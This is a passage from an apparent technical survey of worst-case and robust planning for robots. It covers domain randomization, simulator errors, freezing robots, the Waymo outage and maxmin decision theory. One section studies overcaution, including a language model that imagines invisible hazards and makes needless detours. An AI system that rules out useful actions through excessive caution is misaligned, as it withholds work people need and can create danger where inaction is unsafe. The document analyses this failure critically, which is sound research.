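The paper equates this local search with the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius ξ, but the two are not equivalent in general. For the robot driving 5 cm from a ledge, a ball of radius 1 cm allowed falls because a few outcomes can move much further than the average. But a local search finds no falls, because no state within 1 cm of the robot's recorded path is over the edge.

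### How training can miss the worst model

Gradient descent has a similar difficulty with the ledge. If the model predicts the robot's position with a standard deviation of 1 cm, an imagined step goes over the edge about 3 times in 10 million. Unless the estimated value already declines near the edge, training has almost no signal to move the prediction toward a fall. A model that predicts falls might fit the recordings nearly as well, but gradient descent may never reach it through small adjustments.

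The network's design also restricts which models training can find. Each of RAMBO's networks predicts a single normal distribution, which can't represent a 70% chance that the gripper holds the cube and a 30% chance that it drops the cube. If a network represents an unfamiliar action and a familiar one similarly, fitting the recordings of the familiar action also determines its prediction for the unfamiliar one. Missing inputs, such as the weather in the courier's model, limit an adversary as they limit an ensemble.

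Each of these failures makes the policy's computed worst-case value too high. The most direct test is to freeze the finished policy and train new adversarial models against it from several starting points, under the same limit on how far they may depart from the data. If any of them gives the policy a lower value, the original training missed a worse model. If none does, a worse one may still exist, so it also helps to test on problems small enough to solve exactly, or to plant a known hazard such as the ledge and leave all falls out of the recordings.

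If the policy earns less reward in a simulator than its computed worst case, researchers can also test whether the simulator's own dynamics satisfy the limit that defines the set of models. If they do, training failed to find a worse model that was in the set, and otherwise the set excluded the simulator's dynamics.

None of the three papers on RAMBO, ROMBRL and ROMI reports training a new adversary against a finished policy. ROMBRL's noise test is much milder than such a test would be, because random disturbances point in all directions and partly cancel out over time. If a robot's state consists of 17 numbers with equally large noise in each, an adversary using disturbances of the same overall size could push the state about four times as far in the most harmful direction as the noise typically does, and could do so at every step.

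## Training across randomized simulators

RAMBO and its successors distort a learned model to expose the errors that a policy depends on. Many robots instead learn in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Nobody knows exactly which friction, masses and motor strengths to enter, so domain randomization gives each uncertain value a range and draws a new value from it before every training episode. A single policy therefore trains on many slightly different simulators.

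*SimVLA* (2026), a system for training kitchen robots, draws each object's mass between 0.1 and 0.5 kg and the cabinet height from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. It also varies the lighting, the camera's position and the objects' colors. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls changes in appearance "visual randomization" and changes in physics "dynamics randomization". *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies randomization to AI agents that use software tools, replacing noisy sensors and friction with noisy text and failed requests.

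The idea dates back at least to 1997, when, according to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed slightly varying a simulator's realistic features and completely randomizing everything in it that has no basis in reality. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate simple objects on a table, using only crude simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. They hoped that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

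Randomization works against model exploitation because a trick that succeeds in only a few of the simulators earns little reward. Simulated scores may not show this benefit. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a vision network to estimate a cube's orientation. Without randomization, the network was off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, it was off by 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization stayed upright in simulation about as often as one trained with it, but when it controlled the real bicycle, the bicycle vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

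The choice of which parameters to randomize also matters. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five kinds of visual and spatial variation on real robots. Of the five, varying the camera position and the table height helped most, and varying all five together worked best.

### The average and the worst fraction

Ordinary domain randomization looks for

max over π of E[V(π, P)],

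where the average runs over simulators P drawn from the designer's distribution, D. This is not a worst case. Suppose 90% of the simulators have a dry floor and 10% a slippery one. A fast gait earns 10 on dry floors and −20 on slippery ones, while a slow gait earns 6 on both. The fast gait averages 7, so training chooses it, and if the real floor is slippery the robot falls. A policy can still exploit an error as long as most of the simulators contain it.

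Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen worst fraction ε of cases. For simulators, it is

CVaR(π) = max over y of [ y − (1/ε) × E[max(y − V(π, P), 0)] ].

The best y is the highest result within the worst fraction ε of results. If ε is 0.5, the worst half of the fast gait's results consists of all the slippery floors and some of the dry ones, so y is 10 and the CVaR is 10 − 2 × (0.1 × 30) = 4. The slow gait now has the higher CVaR, at 6, as it does for any ε below 0.75. Setting ε to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks toward zero the rule approaches max-min.

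CVaR is also a worst case over an ambiguity set. It equals the lowest average return that Nature can produce by reweighting the simulators, if it can multiply each one's probability under D by at most 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, Nature can raise the share of slippery floors from 10% to 100%. But a simulator that D never draws keeps a probability of zero, just as an unobserved outcome does in a KL ball.

Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that measures such as CVaR take likelihood into account, unlike a strict worst case. They therefore need probabilities, which in domain randomization are usually a designer's guess.

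*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned CVaR into a training method. In each round, it draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and improves the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the runs, which is 24 runs when ε is 0.1. Using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, so the first 100 rounds use every run. The researchers trained policies on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested them across a grid of these values.

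| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the gain in mean return came from randomizing the simulator. Concentrating on the worst 10% of runs then lowered the mean by 5% and doubled the 10th percentile. A return above about 2,500 roughly indicates that the hopper finished the episode without falling. The 5th percentile was below that, which suggests that the hopper still fell in at least one test in 20. This may be partly because EPOpt selects bad runs rather than bad simulators. It does only one run in each simulator, so a run with an unlucky start in an easy simulator can be selected in place of a run in a hard one.

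### Simulation optimization bias

Training can draw only a limited number of simulators, and a policy can overfit to them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Write J(π) for the average value of a policy over the whole distribution and Jₙ(π) for its average over n drawn simulators. The bias is

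E[max over π of Jₙ(π)] − max over π of J(π).

This is the optimizer's curse applied to simulators, so the bias is never negative.

Suppose each simulated world has a north road and a south road, only one of which is ever open, with equal probability, and the courier can only choose "always north" or "always south". Either policy gets through in half of all worlds. In a single sampled world, the better policy gets through every time, so its measured success rate has a bias of 50 percentage points. The average bias falls to 25 points with two sampled worlds and about 4 with 100.

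Adding simulators never increases the expected bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators is the mean of its average scores on the n + 1 subsets that each leave out one simulator. A single policy can't beat the mean of the best scores achieved by choosing a separate policy for each subset.

Muratore and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, trains a candidate policy on one batch of simulators. It then trains several comparison policies, each on a fresh batch, and measures how much worse the candidate performs than each comparison policy on that policy's batch. If a statistical upper bound on the average performance gap is too large, SPOTA starts again with more simulators.

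They compared SPOTA, EPOpt and training on a single simulator on two real machines, a plate that tilts to center a ball and a cart that balances a pole. The single-simulator policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. SPOTA and EPOpt both succeeded in most cases, so the experiment supports randomizing the simulator more than it supports either objective. In simulation, EPOpt gave up some performance under normal conditions for better performance under hard ones, such as low friction.

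The gap between simulation and reality was larger for the cart. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear. SPOTA's bound doesn't cover such effects because it assumes the real machine is a draw from the distribution of simulators.

### A guarantee for the average

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, make the same assumption and bound how much a policy trained on the average can lose in the real world. If some policy falls short of the best possible value by at most C in every simulator, then the policy with the highest average value has an average shortfall of at most C. No shortfall is negative, so if the simulator that matches reality has probability w, this policy's shortfall there is at most C/w. With 100 equally likely simulators and a C of 2, the shortfall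 in the real world could be as large as 200.

To find a small C, they construct a policy that learns which simulator it is in while it acts. For K simulators and episodes of H steps, the resulting bound on the real loss is of order

d √(K³H log(KH)),

where d limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Making the episodes four times as long roughly doubles the bound, so the loss per step halves.

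The policy needs memory to identify which simulator it is in. Mistakes must also be reversible. Chen and colleagues show that without a limit on d, the loss can grow in proportion to H, so the theorem doesn't usefully bound the loss from a first mistake that does permanent damage.

When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing a simulator that matches reality exactly is zero, so the bound uses the probability of drawing one close to reality. It also requires the policy's value to change smoothly across these close simulators. Suppose ten parameters are drawn uniformly and independently, and the designer doubles all ten ranges to be safe. The chance of a close draw falls by a factor of 1,024, and the main term of the bound grows by the same factor.

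### Ranges that widen automatically

OpenAI's robot hand seems to contradict this, since it did best with the widest ranges. Training began with one simulator set to measurements of the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly fixed one parameter at an end of its range, drew the others at random from theirs, and measured the policy's average performance. It moved that end outward if the average was above an upper threshold and inward if it was below a lower one.

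Akkaya and colleagues first tested this on turning a block to a series of target positions, with a maximum score of 50. They ran 500 trials of each policy in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Ranges | Average score in simulation | Average score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

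The run with the widest ranges was also longer and used more computing power, so width doesn't explain all of the last gain. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed 60% of attempts that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of those that needed 26, again in 10 trials. That cube had sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and zero.

The policy had a memory and used it much as Chen and colleagues' theory requires. A small separate network could predict from the policy's internal state during the block task, with over 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average, though nobody had trained the policy to record this. In simulation, the policy also flipped the cube faster as a trial went on, and slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory.

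These ranges widen as long as the policy keeps performing well, whether or not the true value is uncertain, whereas an ambiguity set can be built from evidence. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s², although it is known to be about 9.8. Such variation presumably helps by standing in for forces that the simulator leaves out.

Starting with wide ranges works less well. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges, wider ranges slowed learning, and they suspect that learning would never start on a hard enough task. A policy that can't tell how slippery a floor is may also walk on every floor as if it were ice. Worst-case training has another problem if the range includes an object too heavy for the robot to lift, because every policy scores zero on that object and the worst case no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Muratore and colleagues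 raise a similar objection to training against an adversary that applies disturbances, since an adversary without limits can always make the task impossible.

Real data can correct the randomization ranges. EPOpt can use Bayes' rule to update its distribution over simulator parameters. In one test, the hopper was far outside the initial distribution, and five trial runs were enough to find a policy that kept it upright. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts the distribution based on how well trained policies perform on the real system.

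### Errors that every draw shares

A simulator's contact solver calculates the forces between touching bodies. Suppose it wrongly treats a cube pinched by one corner as firmly held. In simulation, the corner grasp succeeds 95% of the time and a full grasp 85%, whatever the cube's mass and friction. In reality, the corner grasp succeeds only 20% of the time, while the full grasp still succeeds 85%. A planner using the average, CVaR or max-min will choose the corner grasp, because that grasp scores higher in every simulator it can sample. Sampling a million simulators would nearly eliminate the simulation optimization bias but wouldn't change the choice. Learned ensembles have the same weakness when their networks share an error.

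Akkaya and colleagues had to correct an error of this kind manually. Their original simulator moved the last two joints of each finger by about the same amount, but in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, then fitted the parameters to recordings of the real hand. Together, these changes improved performance significantly.

Varying the wrong parameters can still help a little. Rajeswaran and colleagues held the hopper's torso mass fixed during training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The policy still coped with a broad range of other masses, though the range was narrower than when mass was varied too. Some of the variation evidently had effects similar to a change in mass. Varying mass and friction can't help in this way with the corner grasp, because it succeeds equally often whatever their values.

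A second simulator with a different contact solver could expose the error. If the second solver is right about corner grasps and supplies half of the episodes, the corner grasp averages 57.5% and training chooses the full grasp. If it supplies only 10%, the corner grasp averages 87.5% and training still chooses it. Training on the worst 10% would still choose the full grasp in that case.

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 human motions in up to three physics engines at once, then tested it in a fourth, MuJoCo. They left out parameter randomization to isolate the effect of the engines.

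| Engines used in training | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The gain over the best single engine was 6.4 points, though Lei and colleagues emphasize the gain of 52.8 points over IsaacSim. Training in one pair of engines gave worse results than training in Genesis alone. When IsaacGym was the unfamiliar engine, training in that same pair gave 40% success, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for training in each of the two engines alone. On a single motion, policies trained in one Isaac engine with randomized parameters succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo tests, while the policy trained in all three engines succeeded in every test. Lei and colleagues also report that their policies worked on a real Unitree G1 robot, but they don't give the number of trials or compare the results with those from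 training in a single engine.

Their theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any single engine, which is less likely than it sounds. If the real outcome of an action is certain, the mixture's Wasserstein distance from it is the weighted average of the engines' distances, which can't be smaller than the best engine's. A mixture can have a smaller maximum error only if the engines go wrong in different situations. For example, one engine might be off by 2 cm when a foot lands and exact when it slides, while another does the reverse. An equal mixture is off by 1 cm on average in both cases. The proof also mixes the engines at every step, whereas each training episode uses only one engine.

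Independently written engines are therefore most useful when they handle contact, motors and time steps differently. They help less with effects that all of them omit, such as the bending parts, play between gears, and wear that Tobin and colleagues listed as missing from the simulators of 2017. If a policy fails in an unfamiliar engine, it probably relied on a quirk of the engines it trained in. A policy that succeeds may still rely on an error that all the engines share.

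Failures on a real robot can reveal such errors and guide the next round of training. In *Fail2Progress* (2025), simulations built around observed failures led to 86% success, compared with 48% for simulations with randomized objects and surroundings. The tests used three different numbers of objects, with 100 trials for each. This approach works only if the simulator can reproduce the failure, which the faulty contact solver could not. Akkaya and colleagues found the finger-joint error more safely. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands while both moved freely, then compared the joint positions.

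## Overcaution, paralysis and unsafe inaction

A second simulator can reveal an error in the first, but adding a model to a worst-case planner's set can only lower an action's score or leave it unchanged. If the set keeps growing, then for each useful action it eventually contains some model that predicts disaster. The planner then rates every action as equally bad, or a guardrail rejects them all. Useful work is lost as a result, and the caution also does harm when doing nothing is unsafe.

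### A car that stops on a fast road

Suppose a self-driving car on a fast road detects an unclear object ahead. It can drive on, pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. The table gives the value of each action under five models.

| Model | Drive on | Pull over | Stop in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The object is a plastic bag | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. The object is solid | −100 | 5 | 0 |
| 3. A bag, but a broken-down van blocks the shoulder | 10 | −100 | 0 |
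| 4. A bag, but a truck behind can't brake in time | 10 | 5 | −100 |
| 5. A solid object, a blocked shoulder and a truck behind | −100 | −100 | −100 |

With only Model 1 in the set, the max-min choice is to drive on. Adding Model 2 changes the choice to pulling over, with a worst case of 5, and adding Model 3 changes it to stopping in the lane, with a worst case of 0. With Model 4 added, all three actions have a worst case of −100. Picking one at random with equal odds would raise the worst case to about −32, but adding Model 5 returns it to −100 for every policy. The rule then cannot rank the policies, even if the chance of Model 5 is one in a million.

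The set of three models may be the most dangerous, because it produces a clear answer with a reassuring lower bound on the outcome. That bound is wrong if a truck is close behind. Stopping looks safe only because none of the models includes a rear-end collision. Refusing to act protects people only if inaction has been separately shown to be safe in that situation. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely by cutting power to its wheels, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent option.

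Worst-case planning over a large set of models can easily rule out every useful action. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting disaster for any given action, and these errors are independent across models and actions. The chance that no model wrongly rules out a given action is 37% with 100 models but only 0.7% with 500. A robot with 20 useful actions and 500 models has an 88% chance of having all 20 ruled out. Rectangular sets make this worse by letting Nature combine the worst transition from every state into a single model. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the plausible-set guardrail could reject every arm before the first pull.

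### Freezing robots

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a similar failure in robots moving through crowds, called the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless maneuvers.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. Real people usually make room, but the robot's models leave that out. Growing uncertainty can also make a robot freeze. If it knows a walker's speed only to within half a meter per second, its forecast of the walker's position can be off by two meters after four seconds, and a few such forecasts fill a corridor. Detours to avoid people can be dangerous too. In one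 cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman tested robot planners in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square meter, a planner that predicted cooperation did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

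Adding a model in which people make room would not help a max-min planner, because the models in which they don't would still determine the worst case. The planner would need evidence strong enough to rule out those models.

Milder overcaution appears well before a robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55.

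A robot can also postpone a decision indefinitely. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a case in which, at each round of planning, waiting a moment longer scores slightly better than committing to either of two paths, so the robot keeps planning and never moves. Overly wide safety margins can cause this by ruling out the first step of both paths.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce overcaution, because it can lead a planner to imagine more hazards. In *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026), the language model Opus 5 assumed that a dry floor had a film of water too thin to see, and chose a detour twice as long. It detoured around 91% of the regions in the test, compared with 82% for the paper's own method, but its judgments also agreed best with the reference answers. A larger thinking budget shifted attention from people to the robot's own safety.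 In one problem, the robot avoided a puddle rather than a person crouching beside a fallen cane.

### Robotaxis at dark signals

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a surge of requests, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

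Some of the stopped cars put people at risk. According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because Waymo's San Francisco fleet had only about 1,000 cars (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

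The outage shows that a stopped car can be a hazard, and that a fallback can fail when many machines need it at once. But it is not evidence about max-min planning. None of these accounts mentions Waymo's cars using it, and Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure was in operational management rather than software.

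If 1,000 cars each send one confirmation request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, nine workers can keep up. If an outage makes every car send 12 requests an hour, the company needs 100 workers. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

Waymo's response includes giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. A worst-case planner could use information like this to rule out some models, which could make useful actions acceptable again without lowering the safety standard.

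### Caution that prevents learning

Inaction also keeps a planner from collecting the data that would shrink its set of models. Suppose a courier knows one road that is open half the time, and the chance that an untried road is open is somewhere between 20% and 90%. In the worst model, trying the other road once loses 0.3 of a delivery on average and reveals nothing useful. In the best model, switching roads would gain 400 deliveries over 1,000 trips. A max-min courier plans only for the worst model, so the courier never tries the other road and the range never narrows.

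The courier who tossed a coin on the first trip did learn, because learning improved the outcome under both models. A max-min planner explores only when exploring has a better worst case than not exploring.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow a policy that works in familiar situations but may be catastrophic elsewhere. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what the policy would have earned. They prove that if every situation is far enough from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. As in the example of permanent heaven and hell, the agent has to take the risk to find out whether the policy would earn 1 every time or cause a huge loss.

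Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only where similarity to familiar situations limits the possible damage. Its average regret approaches zero when situations are drawn from a fixed distribution. But they assume that abstaining is safe, so the result doesn't apply to the car on the fast road.

### Asking for help

An agent paralyzed by caution can defer to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, does this whenever its worst-case value is zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when an agent can stay safe while needing help less and less often.

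They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the agent's whole run, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. This is stricter than an ordinary regret bound. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T steps has an average error that tends to zero, but it still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and any one of them could be catastrophic.

Their first result is negative. In general, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. To do better, the agent has to be able to apply advice about one situation to similar ones. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two situations x and x′,

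|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If the mentor's advice came from a nearly identical situation, following it in the current one reduces safety only slightly. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's expected shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world that never resets. When n numbers describe a situation, the paper's regret bound over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the bound on average regret per step takes 2²², or about 4 million, times as many steps.

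These guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor, so they no longer provide the absolute floor. They also require the mentor to answer before the agent acts, which is difficult if thousands of requests arrive together. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never carry out. Letting the mentor choose the action avoids that problem.

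### Percentiles, soft averages and baselines

Other remedies change what the planner maximizes. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied for MDPs in 2010, lets each policy fail under a small share of the posterior. For a chosen share ε, the planner looks for

max over π of [ the highest y for which Pr(V(π, P) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε ].

In the car example, suppose Model 1 has a probability of 90%, Models 2, 3 and 4 have 3% each, and Model 5 has 1%. Every action leads to disaster with probability 4%. With ε at 5%, the percentile criterion scores driving on at 10, pulling over at 5 and stopping at 0, so the car drives on. A max-min planner that covers 95% of the posterior might include only Models 1, 2 and 3. It would stop the car, which gives up reward without making disaster less likely. The choices differ because the max-min planner leaves out the same models for every action, while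 the percentile criterion leaves out each policy's worst cases separately.

That criterion gives no protection in the cases it leaves out. The car's score for driving on would still be 10 if the penalty for a crash were a million points instead of 100, whereas CVaR would include the larger loss.

With a finite ensemble, a planner can apply the percentile idea by maximizing the kth-lowest predicted value, where k = 1 is the strict worst case. Lin and colleagues, in their work on hybrid Bayesian beliefs, object that this ignores the information in all but one model. They instead average over the lowest predictions, weighting each prediction q in proportion to exp(−q/λ). If three models predict values of 2, 5 and 8 and λ is 3, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the average is 3.3. This average approaches the worst case of 2 as λ shrinks and the ordinary average of 5 as λ grows.

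Soft-robust averages like this one can keep a single pessimistic model from determining the score by itself. However, they lose the basic guarantee that the score won't exceed the true value when the set contains the true model. If the model that predicts 2 is true, a score of 3.3 is too high.

A fourth remedy keeps the worst case but measures each policy against a trusted baseline, b:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒰 of (V(π, P) − V(b, P)) ].

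Suppose the car's baseline is to pull over. In Model 5, every action is worth −100, so every action's difference from the baseline is zero and the model no longer affects the choice. If no policy is at least as good as the baseline in every model and better in some, the planner can keep the baseline. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline in reality. However, the planner no longer protects against the baseline's own failures, so in Model 3 the car still hits the van.

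A baseline can also allow some exploration. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step, the designers require an average of 0.7, and a failed experiment earns nothing. The agent can experiment on one step in eight. Liaw and Plaut point out that earlier methods of this kind generally need to know how far the baseline exceeds the requirement and to limit the damage that any one step can do. The second condition fails when a catastrophe is possible.

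### What pessimism costs on recorded data

Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. Newer experiments show that the harm depends on the data. Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behavior and the range of situations it covered. Their method, NEUBAY, which averages over an ensemble, was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15, and cautious methods usually won.

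NEUBAY differs from its competitors in many ways, so a better test of pessimism is to add a penalty for ensemble disagreement to NEUBAY itself. The table shows average scores as the penalty grows.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Manipulating objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
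| Ant robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A weak penalty barely changed the D4RL locomotion scores, while the strongest lowered scores by 28% on D4RL and 34% on NeoRL. The comparison somewhat favors having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without one.

The effect of the penalty varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Heavy penalties significantly hurt results on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, but a suitable penalty nearly doubled the score on a medium-quality Hopper dataset, from 54.2 to 105.8. Against the general pattern, it also raised the score on a Hopper dataset of random actions from 24.5 to 48.2. Every penalty made results worse on the maze data, despite their narrow coverage. The best penalty strength varied, and finding it required testing policies in the real environment.

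By contrast, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, PSPO, that performed well without penalizing disagreement between models. PSPO generates imagined experience by drawing from ten models according to their weights. It had the highest score on 13 of 18 locomotion datasets and averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest pessimistic competitor. The paper gives a p-value of 0.029 for that difference, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

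PSPO lost on all three datasets of random actions and on two of the three from expert policies. The losses on random data seem to conflict only partly with NEUBAY's results on low-quality data, because NEUBAY came first on only one of the three D4RL random datasets. PSPO also penalizes policies for departing from the recorded behavior, which probably helps when that behavior is competent and hurts when it is random.

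This penalty also means that PSPO isn't a pure test of averaging against caution. Removing the penalty lowered scores by 5% to 79%. Giving all ten models equal weight lowered them by 2% to 68%. PSPO normally favors models whose predictions agree with its current value estimates, so a model could gain weight by sharing an error with those estimates. On three HalfCheetah datasets, the weights were so concentrated that the ten models counted as no more than about two. PSPO's predicted returns were also consistently higher than the returns it earned, so they weren't a lower bound on its actual returns.

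All these benchmarks use simulations in which a failure reduces the reward and the next episode starts afresh. They therefore measure how much pessimism reduces performance when mistakes are recoverable, but provide little evidence about its value when one mistake could be fatal. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical uses.

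## Objections from decision theory to maximizing the worst case

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a reasonable agent would want to maximize its worst case, and much of the argument goes back to a puzzle about an urn. Experiments can measure how much reward a planner loses by being pessimistic, but they can't settle this question.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. With a prize of $90 (Ellsberg used $100), the expected value of each bet depends on the mix:

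| Bet wins on | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $60 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $90 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, while the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both of its bets and cancels out.

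The pattern violates the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for Bayesian decision theory. Under the principle, if two options pay the same in some outcome, the size of that shared payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. Here the shared payment on yellow is $0 in the first pair and $90 in the second. Ellsberg reports that some thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing the conflict.

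A planner that maximizes the lowest expected value makes both common choices. (A rule that looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent, because every bet can lose.)

### What the axioms prove

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper they published in 1989, turned this behavior into a theory. An option specifies what the agent gets in each state of the world, which may be a lottery with known odds. Mixing two options means using known odds to decide which one pays. They assume that:

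1. The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive.
2. If the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing each, in the same proportion, with something that is the same in every state (certainty independence).
3. If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse (continuity).
4. An option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
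5. If f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
6. The agent isn't indifferent between all options.

The urn shows why the second axiom covers only mixtures with a constant option. Bets on black and on yellow each have a floor of $0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them wins one time in three whatever the urn contains, so its floor is $30. The usual independence axiom covers mixtures with any option and would rule out this gain from hedging.

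Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks every option f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The sixth axiom makes C unique.

The theorem starts from a person's preferences and derives the set C that reproduces them. Two people with the same information about the urn can therefore have different sets. One may consider every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, while another behaves as if there were between 15 and 45, the range that *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) uses in its version of the urn. C thus reflects caution as well as knowledge. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer another reading, in which C holds the possible distributions in a statistical problem. This is closer to an engineer's ambiguity set, which comes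 from data before anyone makes a choice.

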